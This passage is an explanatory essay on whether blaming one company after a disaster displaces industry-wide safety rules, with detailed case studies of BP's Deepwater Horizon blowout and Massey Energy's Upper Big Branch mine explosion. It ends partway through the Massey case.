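# Blaming one company for a disaster, and what it does to industry-wide safety reform

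## How blame on one company could displace rules for all

After an industrial disaster, people disagree about whether the cause lay in one company or in its whole industry. The company running the oil well, mine or train may have been unusually careless, or it may have been doing roughly what every other company in the industry does and been unlucky. Which explanation the public and its representatives believe can affect what the government does next.

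The *one-firm explanation* is the claim that a disaster happened because one company departed from its industry's normal practice. The *industry-wide explanation* is the claim that it came from practices, incentives or gaps in oversight that other companies share. The obvious response to the first explanation is *enforcement*, meaning action against a particular company or person under existing law, such as a prosecution, fine, settlement or suspended permit. Under the second explanation, punishing one company leaves the others as they were, so the obvious response is an *industry-wide rule*, a law or regulation that binds every company doing the activity, whether or not it has had an accident.

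A government can take enforcement action against one company and also make rules for the whole industry. The claim is that, in practice, enforcement against one company uses up the pressure that would have produced an industry-wide rule, an effect called *displacement* here. The usual examples are American: BP after the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010, Massey Energy after the Upper Big Branch mine explosion of the same year, Uber after one of its self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, and Norfolk Southern after the derailment at East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023. The question now also applies to frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, since xAI and OpenAI each had a serious incident in 2026.

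### The steps, and who gains from them

Displacement is a chain of events, and at each link somebody is better off for it.

1. Somebody with standing calls the company an exception. It might be a peer company (another company in the same industry), a trade association, a regulator or a prosecutor. Peer companies have the plainest interest, because their own practices drop out of the discussion. A regulator has one too, if its inspectors had been approving the same practices elsewhere.
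2. Listeners infer that existing law was adequate and that this company broke it. That suits the agency that wrote the current rules, and any legislator who voted against stricter ones before the disaster.
3. The remedy becomes punishment. Prosecutors get a defendant. Politicians can promise that somebody will pay, and they don't have to vote for anything that would cost other employers in their districts money.
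4. A guilty plea or a settlement marks the matter closed. Here the blamed company gains something as well: it pays, but it knows how much, and its shareholders can stop guessing. Victims may get compensation sooner than a trial would have brought it.
5. The bill loses urgency. A committee chair puts off the hearing, or the sponsors turn to something else. Peer companies avoid the cost of complying. The people who work at their sites or live near them go on carrying the risk, and most of them never hear that there was a bill.

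Blame on one company could displace rules for the whole industry without anyone planning it. A prosecutor who tells a jury that a company behaved outrageously is doing their job, and may have no view on pending legislation.

### Causal stories, incidents and symptoms

The idea that rival explanations of a harm compete, and that the winning one shapes policy, predates these cases. The political scientist Deborah Stone set it out in *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (Political Science Quarterly, 1989). She defined a causal story as an account of how a bad condition came about and who or what is responsible for it. She sorted these stories into four types by whether anyone acted on purpose and whether anyone intended the result. In accidental stories, the cause is fate or luck, and the textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* gives hurricanes and floods as examples. Intentional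 stories concern people who knowingly caused harm, such as companies that put profit ahead of controlling their pollution. Inadvertent stories cover deliberate acts with results that nobody wanted, including carelessness. In mechanical stories, the harm comes through a machine, or through a person who carries out someone else's will like a machine.

A company that has just had a disaster wants the public to accept an accidental story. Its critics usually tell an intentional one, or an inadvertent one that stresses carelessness. Stone's types classify these stories by purpose and intent, not by how many companies are at fault. The textbook's other example of an intentional cause is the cigarette manufacturers, who make up most of an industry. An intentional story can therefore lead to a statute as easily as to an indictment. For blame on one company to displace rules for all, the audience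 must also believe that no other company did the same.

In *From ‘Normal Incidents’ to Political Crises*, Brändström and Kuipers (2003) examined something close to that further element in government. They studied how policy-makers tried to direct the blame in two cases: the alleged submarine intrusions into Swedish waters, and the Dutch military's part in the fall of Srebrenica, a Bosnian town under United Nations protection. People disputed whether the event violated core public values, whether it was an operational incident or a symptom of an endemic problem, and who had to answer for it. In a later review, *Accountability and Blame Avoidance After Crises*, Kuipers and Brändström call these three disputes severity, agency and responsibility.

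The dispute over whether a disaster is an isolated incident or a symptom of a wider problem matters most for displacement. *Blame Games* (Resodihardjo, 2023) restates the prediction that blame will probably land on a person or organisation at the operational level if people see a crisis as a one-off, whereas attention will move to the strategic or political level, for instance to a minister, if they see it as a symptom of something bigger. This looks much like displacement if a drilling company takes the place of the operational unit and a regulator or legislature takes the place of the minister.

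The 2003 framework is an imperfect fit for companies, because blame in ministries and armies travels up and down a chain of command, while peer companies don't command one another. A theory about levels of responsibility therefore helps little in explaining why a rival driller escapes attention after a blowout. The framework makes displacement plausible, but it isn't evidence that displacement happens to companies.

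Whether a disaster is treated as an isolated incident or a symptom of a wider problem is sometimes decided before anyone has investigated. Whoever commissions an inquiry writes its terms of reference, and Resodihardjo points out that the wording can exclude some actors from the investigation. Kuipers and Brändström mention inquiries into football stadium disasters at times when hooliganism worried politicians. Such an inquiry may concentrate on the hooligans and neglect crowd control, which was the ground operators' responsibility. By the same logic, an inquiry whose brief is to find the cause of an explosion at one mine has no particular reason to inspect other mines.

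There are reasons to expect the narrower explanation to prevail. Maurizio Catino, in a 2008 literature review cited by Kuipers and Brändström, concluded that scientists favour organisational explanations of accidents but that the logic of individual blame often prevails in real life. People who argue for shared fault can also be criticised for it. Bovens and 't Hart (2016), in *Revisiting the study of policy failures*, recall the reception of *The Sleepwalkers*, Christopher Clark's history of the outbreak of the First World War, which traced the war to a political culture that the European powers shared. Critics in Germany portrayed him as an apologist. A legislator who says that the whole industry drills this way runs a similar risk of sounding like defence counsel, especially because the blamed company has a strong incentive to make the same argument.

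### Where the chain can break

The weakest step is probably the inference from "this company was an exception" to "existing law was adequate". The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because a company can be far worse than its peers and still have operated for years with a valid permit, under inspectors who had no power to close it and fines too small to affect it. Such a company is a reason for a new law, since the old one failed to stop it. Whether legislators see it that way is an empirical question, and experiments have tested how such framing changes what people want done.

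Timing is another difficulty. Kuipers and Brändström report that accident investigations usually finish within a year or two and that trials take longest. Litigation over the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal ran for more than twenty years. Media attention fades much sooner. Kuipers and Brändström cite work by Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan in which it subsided after a three-week peak, even for issues that no inquiry followed. If a company enters a plea years after the disaster, the reform bill has usually passed or failed already, so the plea can't have caused it to fail. Blame would then have to displace reform earlier, through the announcement of a criminal investigation and the expectation that someone will be punished. That is possible, but it's harder to observe than a dated settlement.

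It is also not obvious that enforcement uses up political pressure. A prosecution may add to it by putting internal emails on the public record and the company back on the front page. *Conclusions* (Boin, 't Hart and McConnell, 2008), the closing chapter of a volume on the politics of crises, tabulates fourteen aftermaths, several of which include both blame and reform. NASA lost key administrators after the Challenger explosion and also overhauled the management and safety practices of the shuttle programme. After Hurricane Katrina, the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency resigned, and policy changed in health, employment and emergency planning. After a hall collapse in Israel, no leading politician suffered, and policy stayed the same even though a commission urged major restructuring. These cases are mostly failures of government, and the chapter warns that they don't form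 a sample from which to generalise. Still, the Israeli case shows that reform can fail even when no single culprit is blamed.

Blame may also move beyond the company. Kuipers and Brändström find that blame seems to move up the hierarchy once it starts to shift. The Dutch cabinet resigned over Srebrenica in 2002, seven years after the town fell. Anger at a company could likewise move up to the regulator that licensed it, and then to the law.

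A broad explanation can also be comfortable. In February 2006 a committee of the House of Representatives called the response to Katrina a "national failure" that reached every level of the community, inside and outside government. Boin and colleagues remark that this was probably a relief to any agency that had expected the committee to single it out. An industry-wide explanation could relieve peer companies in the same way if it spread the blame so thinly that no particular body had to act.

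### What the one-firm explanation is not

Blaming a company differs from blaming a worker. *Scapegoats and systems* (2014), a blog summary of a paper by James Reason, describes his contrast between a person approach to human error, the search for somebody to hold responsible, and a system approach, the search for a root cause. A railway that dismisses a driver and changes nothing else is taking the person approach. An explanation that blames one company can find systemic faults in its budgets, culture and board, yet still treat that company as unlike the rest of the industry. It may appeal to people partly because it sounds structural. The two kinds of blame can also occur together. The operator of the equipment is usually a company, but in the Uber case it was also the person in the driver's seat.

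Blaming one company could displace industry-wide rules even if the company is guilty of everything on the indictment. The effect on a bill could be as strong as if the company were innocent, or stronger, because a guilty company is easier to present as an exception. The company therefore need not be a scapegoat in the strict sense, meaning a party that is innocent or at least did nothing that mattered.

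Some companies really are worse than their peers, and it is fair to say so. Resodihardjo notes that a strong reputation makes an actor harder to attack and that a repeated crisis attracts more blame. The companies that critics manage to isolate will therefore tend to have bad records already, and punishing such a company can be the right remedy. But showing that a company was worse doesn't establish the one-firm explanation, which also requires that the difference caused the disaster. A mine could have twice as many safety violations as its neighbours and still explode because of a practice they all follow.

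Resodihardjo describes another way blame can hinder reform. People who expect to lose their jobs won't talk openly about what went wrong, so an organisation learns less from the crisis. This is a loss of information, whereas displacement is a loss of political pressure. Both might end with a punished company and no new rule, but they would need different remedies. Protecting witnesses would help people speak openly but wouldn't help a stalled bill.

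### Five questions for each case

A disaster, a punished company and a failed bill are not enough to show displacement, because most bills fail anyway. Five questions help distinguish displacement from coincidence.

1. Who made the claim that the company was an exception? Displacement is more credible if the speakers had something to lose from an industry-wide rule, as peer companies and their trade associations do. If the claim came only from journalists or from the victims' lawyers, somebody still has to show how it reached the legislature.

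2. Was the claim accurate? The best evidence compares the company with its peers: inspection records, accident rates, an investigator's finding on whether other companies used the same equipment or procedure. An accurate claim can still displace a rule. It changes how much anyone should regret the loss, though, since a rule aimed at a fault that only one company had would have achieved little.

3. Did legislators use the claim against a bill? Floor speeches, committee statements and letters are the places to look, and this is the nearest thing to direct evidence. Silence counts against displacement, but not decisively, because a bill that nobody bothered to introduce leaves no debate to read.

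4. Does another cause explain the outcome as well? In the United States Congress the usual candidates are a change in which party controls a chamber, Senate procedure (most bills need 60 of 100 votes to end debate), lobbying, and the cost of the proposed rule. Plain inertia belongs with them. *Governing after crisis*, the volume that Boin and colleagues' chapter concludes, treats it as conventional wisdom that established policies are very hard to change radically, even when they fail miserably. If the same members had opposed the same bill before the disaster, for the same reasons, the one-firm explanation has little left to explain.

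5. Did regulators make rules although the legislature did not? An agency can often bind a whole industry under powers it already has. Where one did so after the disaster, pressure for an industry-wide rule survived the enforcement and took another route, and at most the one-firm explanation displaced a statute.

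## BP and the Deepwater Horizon blowout, 2010

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas surged up an exploration well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the rig above it, the Deepwater Horizon. Eleven workers died. According to The Journalist's Resource, about 5 million barrels spilled over 87 days while neither BP nor the government could plug the well. BP operated the well, called Macondo, and owned most of it. It had hired the rig and much of its crew from Transocean, and Halliburton to pump the cement that should have sealed the bottom of the well.

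### The hearing of 15 June 2010

Eight weeks later, with the oil still flowing, a House subcommittee questioned the heads of BP America, ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell's American company. The transcript, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Drilling Down on America's Energy Future* (2013), is a rare direct record of peer companies attributing a disaster to one firm. Rex Tillerson of ExxonMobil called the accident "a dramatic departure from the industry norm in deepwater drilling", but a few sentences later he said that investigators still needed to find out whether BP's risks had gone beyond industry norms.

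When Henry Waxman, who chaired the full committee, pressed for details, Tillerson said, "We would not have drilled the well the way they did." BP had run a single string of steel casing the full length of the well, which left one seal at the wellhead as the only barrier to gas if the cement failed. Tillerson said ExxonMobil would have hung a shorter liner and tied it back to the wellhead, used a different cement, tested that cement before removing the heavy drilling mud that held the pressure down, and locked the seal in place. The heads of Shell and ConocoPhillips agreed that they wouldn't have drilled the well that way, and John Watson of Chevron said his company wouldn't have run the full string. Lamar McKay of BP answered that, to his knowledge, the design was not unusual for the Gulf. Roll Call's *BP Becomes Target of Congress, and Its Peers* reported that McKay sat at the far end of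 the table and got little support from the others.

Two Republicans treated the existing safety rules as adequate, an inference that lets blame for one company displace industry-wide reform. Cliff Stearns of Florida asked executives from BP's four peers whether any safety measures could have prevented the accident. Tillerson replied that the measures were already in the industry's standards, and Stearns concluded that BP had acted recklessly and should pay for all the damage. Michael Burgess of Texas worried that Congress would rush into legislation. He quoted two widows of men killed on the rig, who had told an earlier hearing that Congress should enforce the existing safety regulations rather than write more.

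But the standards Tillerson meant were largely optional. They came from the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's trade association. When Mike Doyle, a Pennsylvania Democrat, pointed out that a company faced no penalty for ignoring the one on cementing, Tillerson guessed that this was right, "other than if you want to live with that risk". Stearns had also asked whether the peers would have kept removing drilling fluid after the inconsistent pressure readings at Macondo, and all four eventually said no. Those readings came from a negative-pressure test, which checks whether a well will hold without the weight of the drilling fluid. In *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter of its final report, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling found that no federal regulation governed that test, and no meaningful one governed cementing.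 Stricter enforcement of federal rules therefore could not have stopped BP on two of the decisions that mattered most, because the rules barely covered them.

The executives who blamed BP were open to some new rules. Watson promised that Chevron would accept any new standard, and added that it already met most of those an industry task force had proposed. Tillerson could live with a cementing regulation if it left engineers room to vary the formula. James Mulva of ConocoPhillips thought the legal limit on an oil company's liability for a spill probably had to rise. They were more guarded about a rule the government had already drafted. In 2009 the offshore regulator, the Minerals Management Service, had proposed requiring operators to run a formal safety management system. When John Dingell of Michigan asked whether any of the executives would oppose finishing that rule, nobody endorsed it,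 and Tillerson said he would have to look up the specifics. Large companies could afford most of what Congress was discussing, and a rule they already followed would have cost smaller drillers more than it cost them.

### Five plans and four sets of walruses

The Democrats disputed the claim that the problem was confined to one firm by citing the companies' own plans for a spill in the Gulf. One contractor, the Response Group, had written all five, and Edward Markey, the subcommittee's chairman, said they were 90 per cent identical. Four of the plans discussed how to protect walruses, which have not lived in the Gulf for 3 million years, and three gave a phone number for a scientist who had died in 2005. All five companies relied on the same spill-response corporation. According to the plans, BP could handle 250,000 barrels a day and ExxonMobil more than 150,000, yet a leak estimated that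 week at no more than 40,000 barrels a day was overwhelming BP. Bart Stupak of Michigan said that BP could be called the one bad apple, except that it had plenty of company. When Stupak asked Tillerson about such spills, Tillerson conceded, "We are not well equipped to handle them."

Tillerson said the companies' plans look alike because they rely on the same boats, booms and skimmers, which it makes sense to share. Parker Griffith of Alabama added that hospitals all treat chest pain in much the same way. This is a fair point, but it doesn't explain why the plans mentioned walruses. Tillerson and Watson blamed that on the regulator's guidelines. If they were right, the government was also at fault. Steve Scalise of Louisiana pressed the point, saying that the Minerals Management Service had approved every one of the plans and asking why nobody from the agency was there to testify.

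The executives were mostly discussing why the well blew out, while the Democrats were mostly discussing why nobody could clean up afterwards. Identical response plans are good evidence that a spill from a Chevron well would have done as much damage, but they are not evidence about whether Chevron would have had the blowout. Tillerson kept returning to this distinction by stressing his company's emphasis on prevention, and the Democrats didn't answer him. The Select Committee on Energy Independence and Global Warming's *Waxman, Markey, Stupak Question Oil Companies on Spill Response Plans* (2010) summarises the letters that the three chairmen sent to the four peers two weeks later. In them, the chairmen again argued from preparedness and told the companies that none of them looked better prepared than BP had been.

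### What the presidential commission found

In January 2011, President Obama's commission on the blowout released a chapter of its report early. The commission concluded that "the root causes are systemic" and might well produce another blowout without reform, the Los Angeles Times (2011) reported. It rejected the explanation that the accident came from aberrant decisions by "rogue industry or government officials". Mother Jones (2011) reported from the same chapter that seven of nine critical decisions on the well had saved time. The commissioners declined to say whether anyone had cut corners on purpose.

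One of the two co-chairs, William Reilly, had not expected to end up there. He had run the Environmental Protection Agency under the first President Bush and sat on the board of ConocoPhillips, so he was hardly hostile to the industry. KPBS (2011) reports that he came to the job expecting a story about one bad actor, BP. Then he saw how deeply Halliburton and Transocean were involved. Both companies, like BP, work in virtually every ocean, and he concluded "reluctantly that we have a systemwide problem". If the same rig company and the same cementing company work for everybody, a rival operator that would never have hired BP may still have had BP's contractors on its own well. (AI developers share contractors in a similar way when they test their models.)

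*Changing Business as Usual* describes what the contractors did. Transocean, the world's largest operator of offshore rigs, employed nine of the eleven men who died. Its crew monitored the well poorly in the last hours before the blowout and failed to divert the gas away from the rig in the first minutes after it began. In a survey Transocean had requested a few weeks earlier, 46 per cent of the crew members questioned said that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe conditions. Halliburton pumped cement that had repeatedly failed the company's own laboratory tests. It had also cemented the Montara well off Australia, which blew out in August 2009 when the seal failed. A separate panel of Coast Guard and Interior Department investigators harshly criticised Transocean in April 2011. Its findings included bypassed gas alarms and too few emergency drills, according to *Report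 blasts Transocean over Deepwater Horizon disaster* (Clanton and Fowler, 2011).

The commission's other evidence concerned the industry and its regulator. Companies in the Gulf reported 79 losses of well control between 1996 and 2009. From 2004 to 2009, offshore workers died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked, although many of the same companies also operated in European waters. API, the industry's main lobbyist, wrote the technical standards that the Interior Department adopted as regulations. One industry representative told the commissioners that API's standards had sunk to the "lowest common denominator". API had resisted the safety-management rule for years, even though many operators in the Gulf already worked under such a system in the North Sea. The commission also found that regulators had lacked the authority, resources and expertise to prevent the companies'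 mistakes, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Panel*.

The argument from contractors shows that other operators were exposed to the same weaknesses, but not that they would have accepted them, since an operator can reject bad cement. The Australian inquiry into Montara declined to criticise Halliburton at all, because the operator controlled the cementing and expected Halliburton only to follow instructions. The commission itself held that BP had overall responsibility at Macondo and was best placed to insist on safety.

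The 79 accidents are suggestive too, but the list doesn't include the number of wells drilled, so nobody can calculate an accident rate from it. BP appears five times, Chevron four times and Shell once. Exxon doesn't appear, which gives Tillerson's argument some support. The commission criticised BP for watching injury rates, which measure occupational safety, and neglecting process safety, the control of large hazards such as fires and blowouts. The comparison of death rates has a similar problem, because death rates among offshore workers are also closer to a measure of occupational safety. A company or country can do well on one kind of safety and badly on the other.

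The best evidence against explaining the blowout by BP's failings alone is probably the lack of regulation. Any operator in the Gulf could have cemented a well and judged its pressure test as BP did without breaking a specific federal rule on either. BP's history does make its failings a plausible explanation, and the commission called its safety lapses "chronic". Three serious incidents struck its Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 2000, an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, and a neglected pipeline in Alaska leaked more than 200,000 gallons of oil in 2006. However, its recent drilling record in the Gulf was reportedly excellent.

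Blaming the whole industry didn't settle how to fix it. Rusch's *Deepwater Horizon Commission Issues Report* quotes the conclusion that the three companies' failures "place in doubt the safety culture of the entire industry". A safety culture is hard to legislate, and the commission wanted both an independent safety agency and reform by the industry itself. According to KPEL's *Reilly*, Reilly, speaking for himself to oil-industry lawyers, called the three companies' mistakes "breathtakingly inept" and asked for an industry-led group to develop safety rules.

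### The penalties and the statutes

Enforcement and rule-making ran side by side for six years.

| Year | Enforcement | Congress | Interior Department |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Justice Department announces a criminal investigation; BP agrees to a $20 billion compensation fund | House passes a drilling bill, 209 to 193; the Senate never takes it up | Moratorium on deepwater drilling; first new safety rules |
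| 2012 | BP agrees to plead guilty to 14 counts and pay $4 billion | RESTORE Act | Final drilling safety rule |
| 2013 | Transocean and Halliburton each plead guilty to a misdemeanour | No drilling safety law | Stricter safety-management rule |
| 2015–16 | Civil settlement of about $20.8 billion | No drilling safety law | Well control rule |

BP pleaded guilty to eleven felony counts over the deaths, two misdemeanours for polluting water and killing birds, and one felony count of obstructing Congress. The obstruction count arose from BP's dealings with Markey's subcommittee, and BP admitted that it had misled the House about how fast the oil was flowing. Markey had demanded an apology from McKay over the same matter in June 2010 and accused the company of "either deliberate deception or gross incompetence". In 2014 a federal judge found BP grossly negligent and assigned it 67 per cent of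 the fault, Transocean 30 per cent and Halliburton 3 per cent. The later civil settlement included $5.5 billion in penalties under the Clean Water Act, and most of the rest went to environmental restoration and to the economic losses of states and local governments.

Nobody went to prison over the blowout. Prosecutors charged BP's two supervisors on the rig, Robert Kaluza and Donald Vidrine, with manslaughter, but the courts threw out half of the counts and prosecutors dropped the rest in 2015. Vidrine pleaded guilty to a pollution misdemeanour and received probation, and a jury acquitted Kaluza of the same charge. Another jury acquitted David Rainey, an executive whom prosecutors accused of lying about the flow of oil. Kurt Mix, a BP engineer who had deleted text messages, won a new trial after his conviction and then pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. A Halliburton manager got a year's probation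 for destroying evidence.

Congress produced much less. The House passed the Consolidated Land, Energy, and Aquatic Resources Act on 30 July 2010. It would have tightened drilling standards, written the break-up of the Minerals Management Service into law and removed the cap on companies' liability for economic damage from offshore spills. The cap, set in 1990, was $75 million, and Congress has never raised it. The Interior Department can adjust it only for inflation, and in 2014 raised it to about $134 million, well under 1 per cent of what BP paid.

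The liability cap is the clearest case in which BP's own conduct may have reduced the pressure to change a general rule. At the June hearing, Roy Blunt, a Missouri Republican with his own bill to change the cap, asked McKay whether BP would rely on it. McKay said that BP would ignore the cap, which was "irrelevant for this particular matter". He was right about this spill, because BP could afford to waive the limit and had promised to pay every legitimate claim, so Louisiana fishermen did not need Congress to lift it. But the promise did nothing for people who might later face a spill from a driller with far less money than BP.

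The only substantial law Congress passed about the spill was the RESTORE Act of July 2012, which sent 80 per cent of the Clean Water Act penalties to a trust fund for the five Gulf states and left drilling safety rules unchanged. Members of both parties from those states wanted the money, and no peer company had to pay any of it. As displacement would predict, Congress agreed on how to spend the blamed company's penalties but not on rules for the other companies. However, legislatures also behave this way when there is money to hand out, whoever is to blame.

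The former commissioners continued to monitor reform as a private group, Oil Spill Commission Action, and issued public grades. They gave Congress a D in April 2012 and a D+ a year later, after it had passed the RESTORE Act. They gave the Obama administration a B both times.

### The rules that the Interior Department wrote

The Deepwater Horizon case is the main complication for the idea that blaming one company displaces industry-wide reform, because industry-wide rules did follow the spill. The Interior Department already had the power to regulate drilling on the outer continental shelf, and it used that power within six months. Its drilling safety rule, announced in September 2010, covered cementing and casing and required the negative-pressure test, which no federal rule had governed before. The rule also made operators get independent confirmation that their blowout preventers could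 cut through drill pipe. A blowout preventer is a stack of valves on the seabed meant to seal a well during a blowout, and the one at Macondo had failed. A second rule, announced at the same time, required every operator to have a safety management system, almost two decades after Britain had adopted the approach.

In April 2016 the department issued the well control rule, its most detailed response to Macondo. Two of the rule's ideas had come up at the June 2010 hearing. Dingell had asked McKay about giving each blowout preventer a second set of pipe-cutting rams, and McKay had agreed that more redundancy might make sense. Joe Barton of Texas, the committee's senior Republican, had raised the idea of sending drilling data onshore, where somebody responsible for safety would watch it. The 2016 rule required both, in some form, on the riskier wells.

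The rule has been rewritten twice since, and its core requirements survived both times. The first Trump administration revised it in May 2019. By the department's count, about four-fifths of the provisions stayed the same, but the revision loosened the requirements for onshore monitoring and dropped a plan for the government to approve the outside inspectors of blowout preventers. The Biden administration tightened the rule again in August 2023. Operators once more had to have a preventer that could close and seal the well at all times, and they had to send data on equipment failures to the government. In January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to review every regulation that burdens domestic energy production. As of late 2026, it is uncertain how much of the 2023 text will survive that review.

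At most, then, blaming one company kept Congress from passing a statute, though the statute would have been worth having. A later administration can rewrite an agency's rule after public comment, as two have done with this one. Only Congress could have abolished the liability cap or created a safety agency by statute, and a later administration couldn't have reversed either change on its own.

### What stopped the Senate

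BP's guilty plea came more than two years after the House bill stalled, so only the expectation of punishment, not the punishment itself, could have swayed the Senate. That expectation was reasonable by mid-June 2010, because the Justice Department had announced its criminal investigation and BP had agreed to the $20 billion fund the day after the hearing.

On 15 July, one month after the hearing, the House Energy and Commerce Committee voted 48 to 0 for a separate bill on blowout prevention that would have bound every operator. Barton, Burgess and Stearns all sat on that committee. The committee's Republicans evidently could agree that BP was unusually reckless and still vote for rules that would also have covered ExxonMobil. The bill never became law, but the vote is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the claim that blaming one company displaces industry-wide reform.

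Most of the obstacles in the Senate had appeared before the rival executives testified. In May Lisa Murkowski of Alaska and then James Inhofe of Oklahoma blocked a bill to raise the liability cap to $10 billion. They argued that only the largest companies could insure themselves against such a sum, so smaller ones would have to leave the Gulf. Some Democrats from oil states shared the worry. This objection has little to do with the claim that BP alone was at fault, because the senators were treating BP as a typical large company and objecting to the cost of the rule. The Senate also failed to give the presidential commission the power to subpoena witnesses, which the House had approved by 420 to 1. Again a Republican objected, although subpoena power would not have imposed a drilling standard on anybody. The likelier cause of that failure is Senate procedure, which lets a single senator block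 quick action.

Opponents could argue more effectively about the moratorium than about safety. In May the Interior Department had ordered a six-month halt to work on 33 deepwater rigs. At the June hearing Scalise estimated that Louisiana would lose 40,000 jobs or more, and John Shadegg of Arizona cited seven experts who complained that the department had added the moratorium to a report after they had reviewed it. Gene Green, a Texas Democrat, said that nobody grounds every airline for six months because one plane crashes. A week later a federal judge in New Orleans blocked the moratorium for much the same reason, doubting that the failure of one rig made all the others dangerous. In this case the one-firm explanation did defeat an industry-wide measure, but only for three weeks. The department then issued a revised moratorium, which it lifted in October.

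The climate bill also hurt the prospects for drilling reform. The House had passed a bill limiting greenhouse gases in 2009, and many Democrats treated the spill as an argument for it. G. K. Butterfield of North Carolina said at the hearing that the disaster showed why Congress couldn't delay energy and climate legislation. Fred Upton of Michigan complained that the committee had sent the executives questions about carbon prices when it should have been asking about the well, and Burgess accused the majority of exploiting a tragedy. The House drilling bill included a new fee on oil and gas from federal land and money for conservation, so a senator could oppose the package for reasons unrelated to well safety. Harry Reid, the Democratic leader, gave up on a climate bill on 22 July, offered a smaller energy bill that included the spill provisions, and shelved that on 3 August because it lacked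 the votes. By then BP had capped the well and the live footage of gushing oil had ended.

The Republican victory in the November 2010 House elections explains why nobody revived the bill, though it came too late to explain why the bill failed that summer. In May 2011, the new House majority passed bills to speed up leasing and permits in the Gulf.

Blaming BP alone was therefore at most a minor cause of the Senate's inaction. It gave a few members a respectable reason to say that existing rules were enough, and BP's promise to pay probably made changing the liability cap seem less urgent. But the cost to small drillers, the 60-vote threshold, the moratorium and the climate bill would very likely have stopped the Senate from acting even if Tillerson had told the subcommittee that everybody drilled the way BP did.

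Tillerson's own company, Exxon, had also been singled out after the Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. The disaster involved a single ship, a notorious captain and a criminal case. Yet seventeen months later Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, with no votes against the final text in either chamber. The Act bound every tanker owner in American waters and set the $75 million liability cap for offshore rigs.

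## Massey Energy and the Upper Big Branch explosion, 2010

On 5 April 2010, fifteen days before the Macondo blowout, methane and coal dust exploded in Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch mine at Montcoal, West Virginia. The explosion killed 29 miners, more than any other American coal mine accident since 1970.

Massey's critics had much stronger evidence that the company was an exception than BP's rivals had about BP, where they had to argue about casing and cement. Some of the evidence against Massey came from its own records. If calling a company an exception tends to persuade legislators that existing law is enough, it should have persuaded them after Upper Big Branch.

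### How Massey differed from other coal companies

Mine operators blow fresh air through a coal mine to carry off methane, and they spread rock dust, usually crushed limestone, to keep the coal dust on the floor and walls from burning. Massey had neglected both precautions. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), the federal agency that inspects mines, concluded that a methane ignition had set off the coal dust. According to EHS Today's *MSHA Says Corporate Culture Led to Upper Big Branch Mine Explosion*, the agency called Massey's unlawful policies and practices, including its intimidation of miners, the root cause. Massey blamed a sudden flood of natural gas from below the mine, an accidental story in Stone's terms, but MSHA rejected that explanation.

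The company also hid hazards from inspectors. MSHA's accident report describes how staff warned miners underground whenever an inspector arrived so the miners could conceal violations. Massey also kept two sets of books. At a briefing covered in Safety+Health's *MSHA*, Kevin Stricklin, who ran MSHA's coal division, explained that a second book is legal, but an operator has to list hazards in the official one. He gave three dates on which Massey's internal book recorded safety problems that the official book omitted.

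West Virginia's governor had appointed a separate panel under Davitt McAteer, a former head of federal mine safety. Its report, *Upper Big Branch* (McAteer, Beall and colleagues, 2011), is subtitled "a failure of basic coal mine safety practices". KUNC's *Report Blasts Massey for Deviance in Safety Culture* (2011) quotes the report's description of a culture at Massey "where deviation became the norm". According to ISHN's *Massey knowingly violated law at Upper Big Branch mine*, the panel found that the company had knowingly broken the law while telling the public that it exceeded industry standards.

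Politicians mostly cited the mine's violation count. Inspectors had found 515 violations there in 2009, which was 76 per cent above the national average, according to Senator Tom Harkin of Iowa's opening statement in the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions' *Putting Safety First* (2011). Inspectors spend far more hours in a large mine and so find more violations, which weakens that comparison. The mine's 54 withdrawal orders that year are harder to explain by size. Such an order makes the operator pull miners out of all or part of a mine until it fixes a problem. Larry Grayson, a mining engineer at Pennsylvania State University, told a House committee that nearly a quarter of the 82 mines in his database had received no orders.

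Cecil Roberts, president of the United Mine Workers, told the senators that 52 miners had died working for Massey in ten years, and that Upper Big Branch was only its fourth-worst mine. He challenged them to find a comparable disaster at the mines that Peabody, Armco and Bethlehem had run in the same part of West Virginia. He pointed out that Massey had now had two, counting the 2006 fire that killed two men at its Aracoma mine.

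Massey was probably worse than its peers, and the differences bear directly on the explosion. No one established as much about BP. Still, the other fatal accidents that Congress kept mentioning, at Sago, Darby and Crandall Canyon, happened at other companies' mines. MSHA picked out 57 mines for special attention within days of the explosion. Massey was also far from the only company to contest its citations, a tactic that had left 16,000 cases waiting for a decision.

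### The argument about bad actors

Three weeks after the explosion, Watzman (2010, *Testimony of Bruce Watzman*) testified for the National Mining Association, the industry's trade group, under the heading "MSHA's Enforcement Authority is Sufficient". He said inspectors could enter a mine without a warrant and close part of it immediately. If they saw an imminent danger, they didn't need to find a violation first. The law also allowed fines of up to $220,000 for flagrant violations and criminal sentences of up to a year. He argued that if MSHA hadn't fully used these powers, Congress should find out why before adding more. Senator Johnny Isakson, a Georgia Republican, read out a similar list at the same hearing, but added that he wasn't saying Congress had done enough.

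The House Committee on Education and Labor's *H.R. 5663, Miner Safety and Health Act of 2010* (2010) records repeated use of the phrase "bad actors" at a July hearing on the bill. John Kline of Minnesota, the committee's senior Republican, wanted to "toughen penalties on bad actors" and make agencies do their job, but only once the investigations were complete. Cathy McMorris Rodgers of Washington said no bad actor should go unpunished, and asked whether MSHA had been enforcing existing laws. In a written statement, Watzman called the agency's authority "adequate but often unexercised" and asked for reforms aimed at "recalcitrant operators".

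By December, opponents were using the argument as a reason to vote against the bill. In the Congressional Record (2010), Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, said his party had consistently urged MSHA to use "all the tools at its disposal" against bad actors. He said the agency was at last doing so, and Congress shouldn't interfere before anyone knew whether the changes worked. Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia objected that the bill would hurt mines operating in good faith and that it didn't look at the whole industry and its regulators. The second objection is hard to reconcile with wanting a narrower bill.

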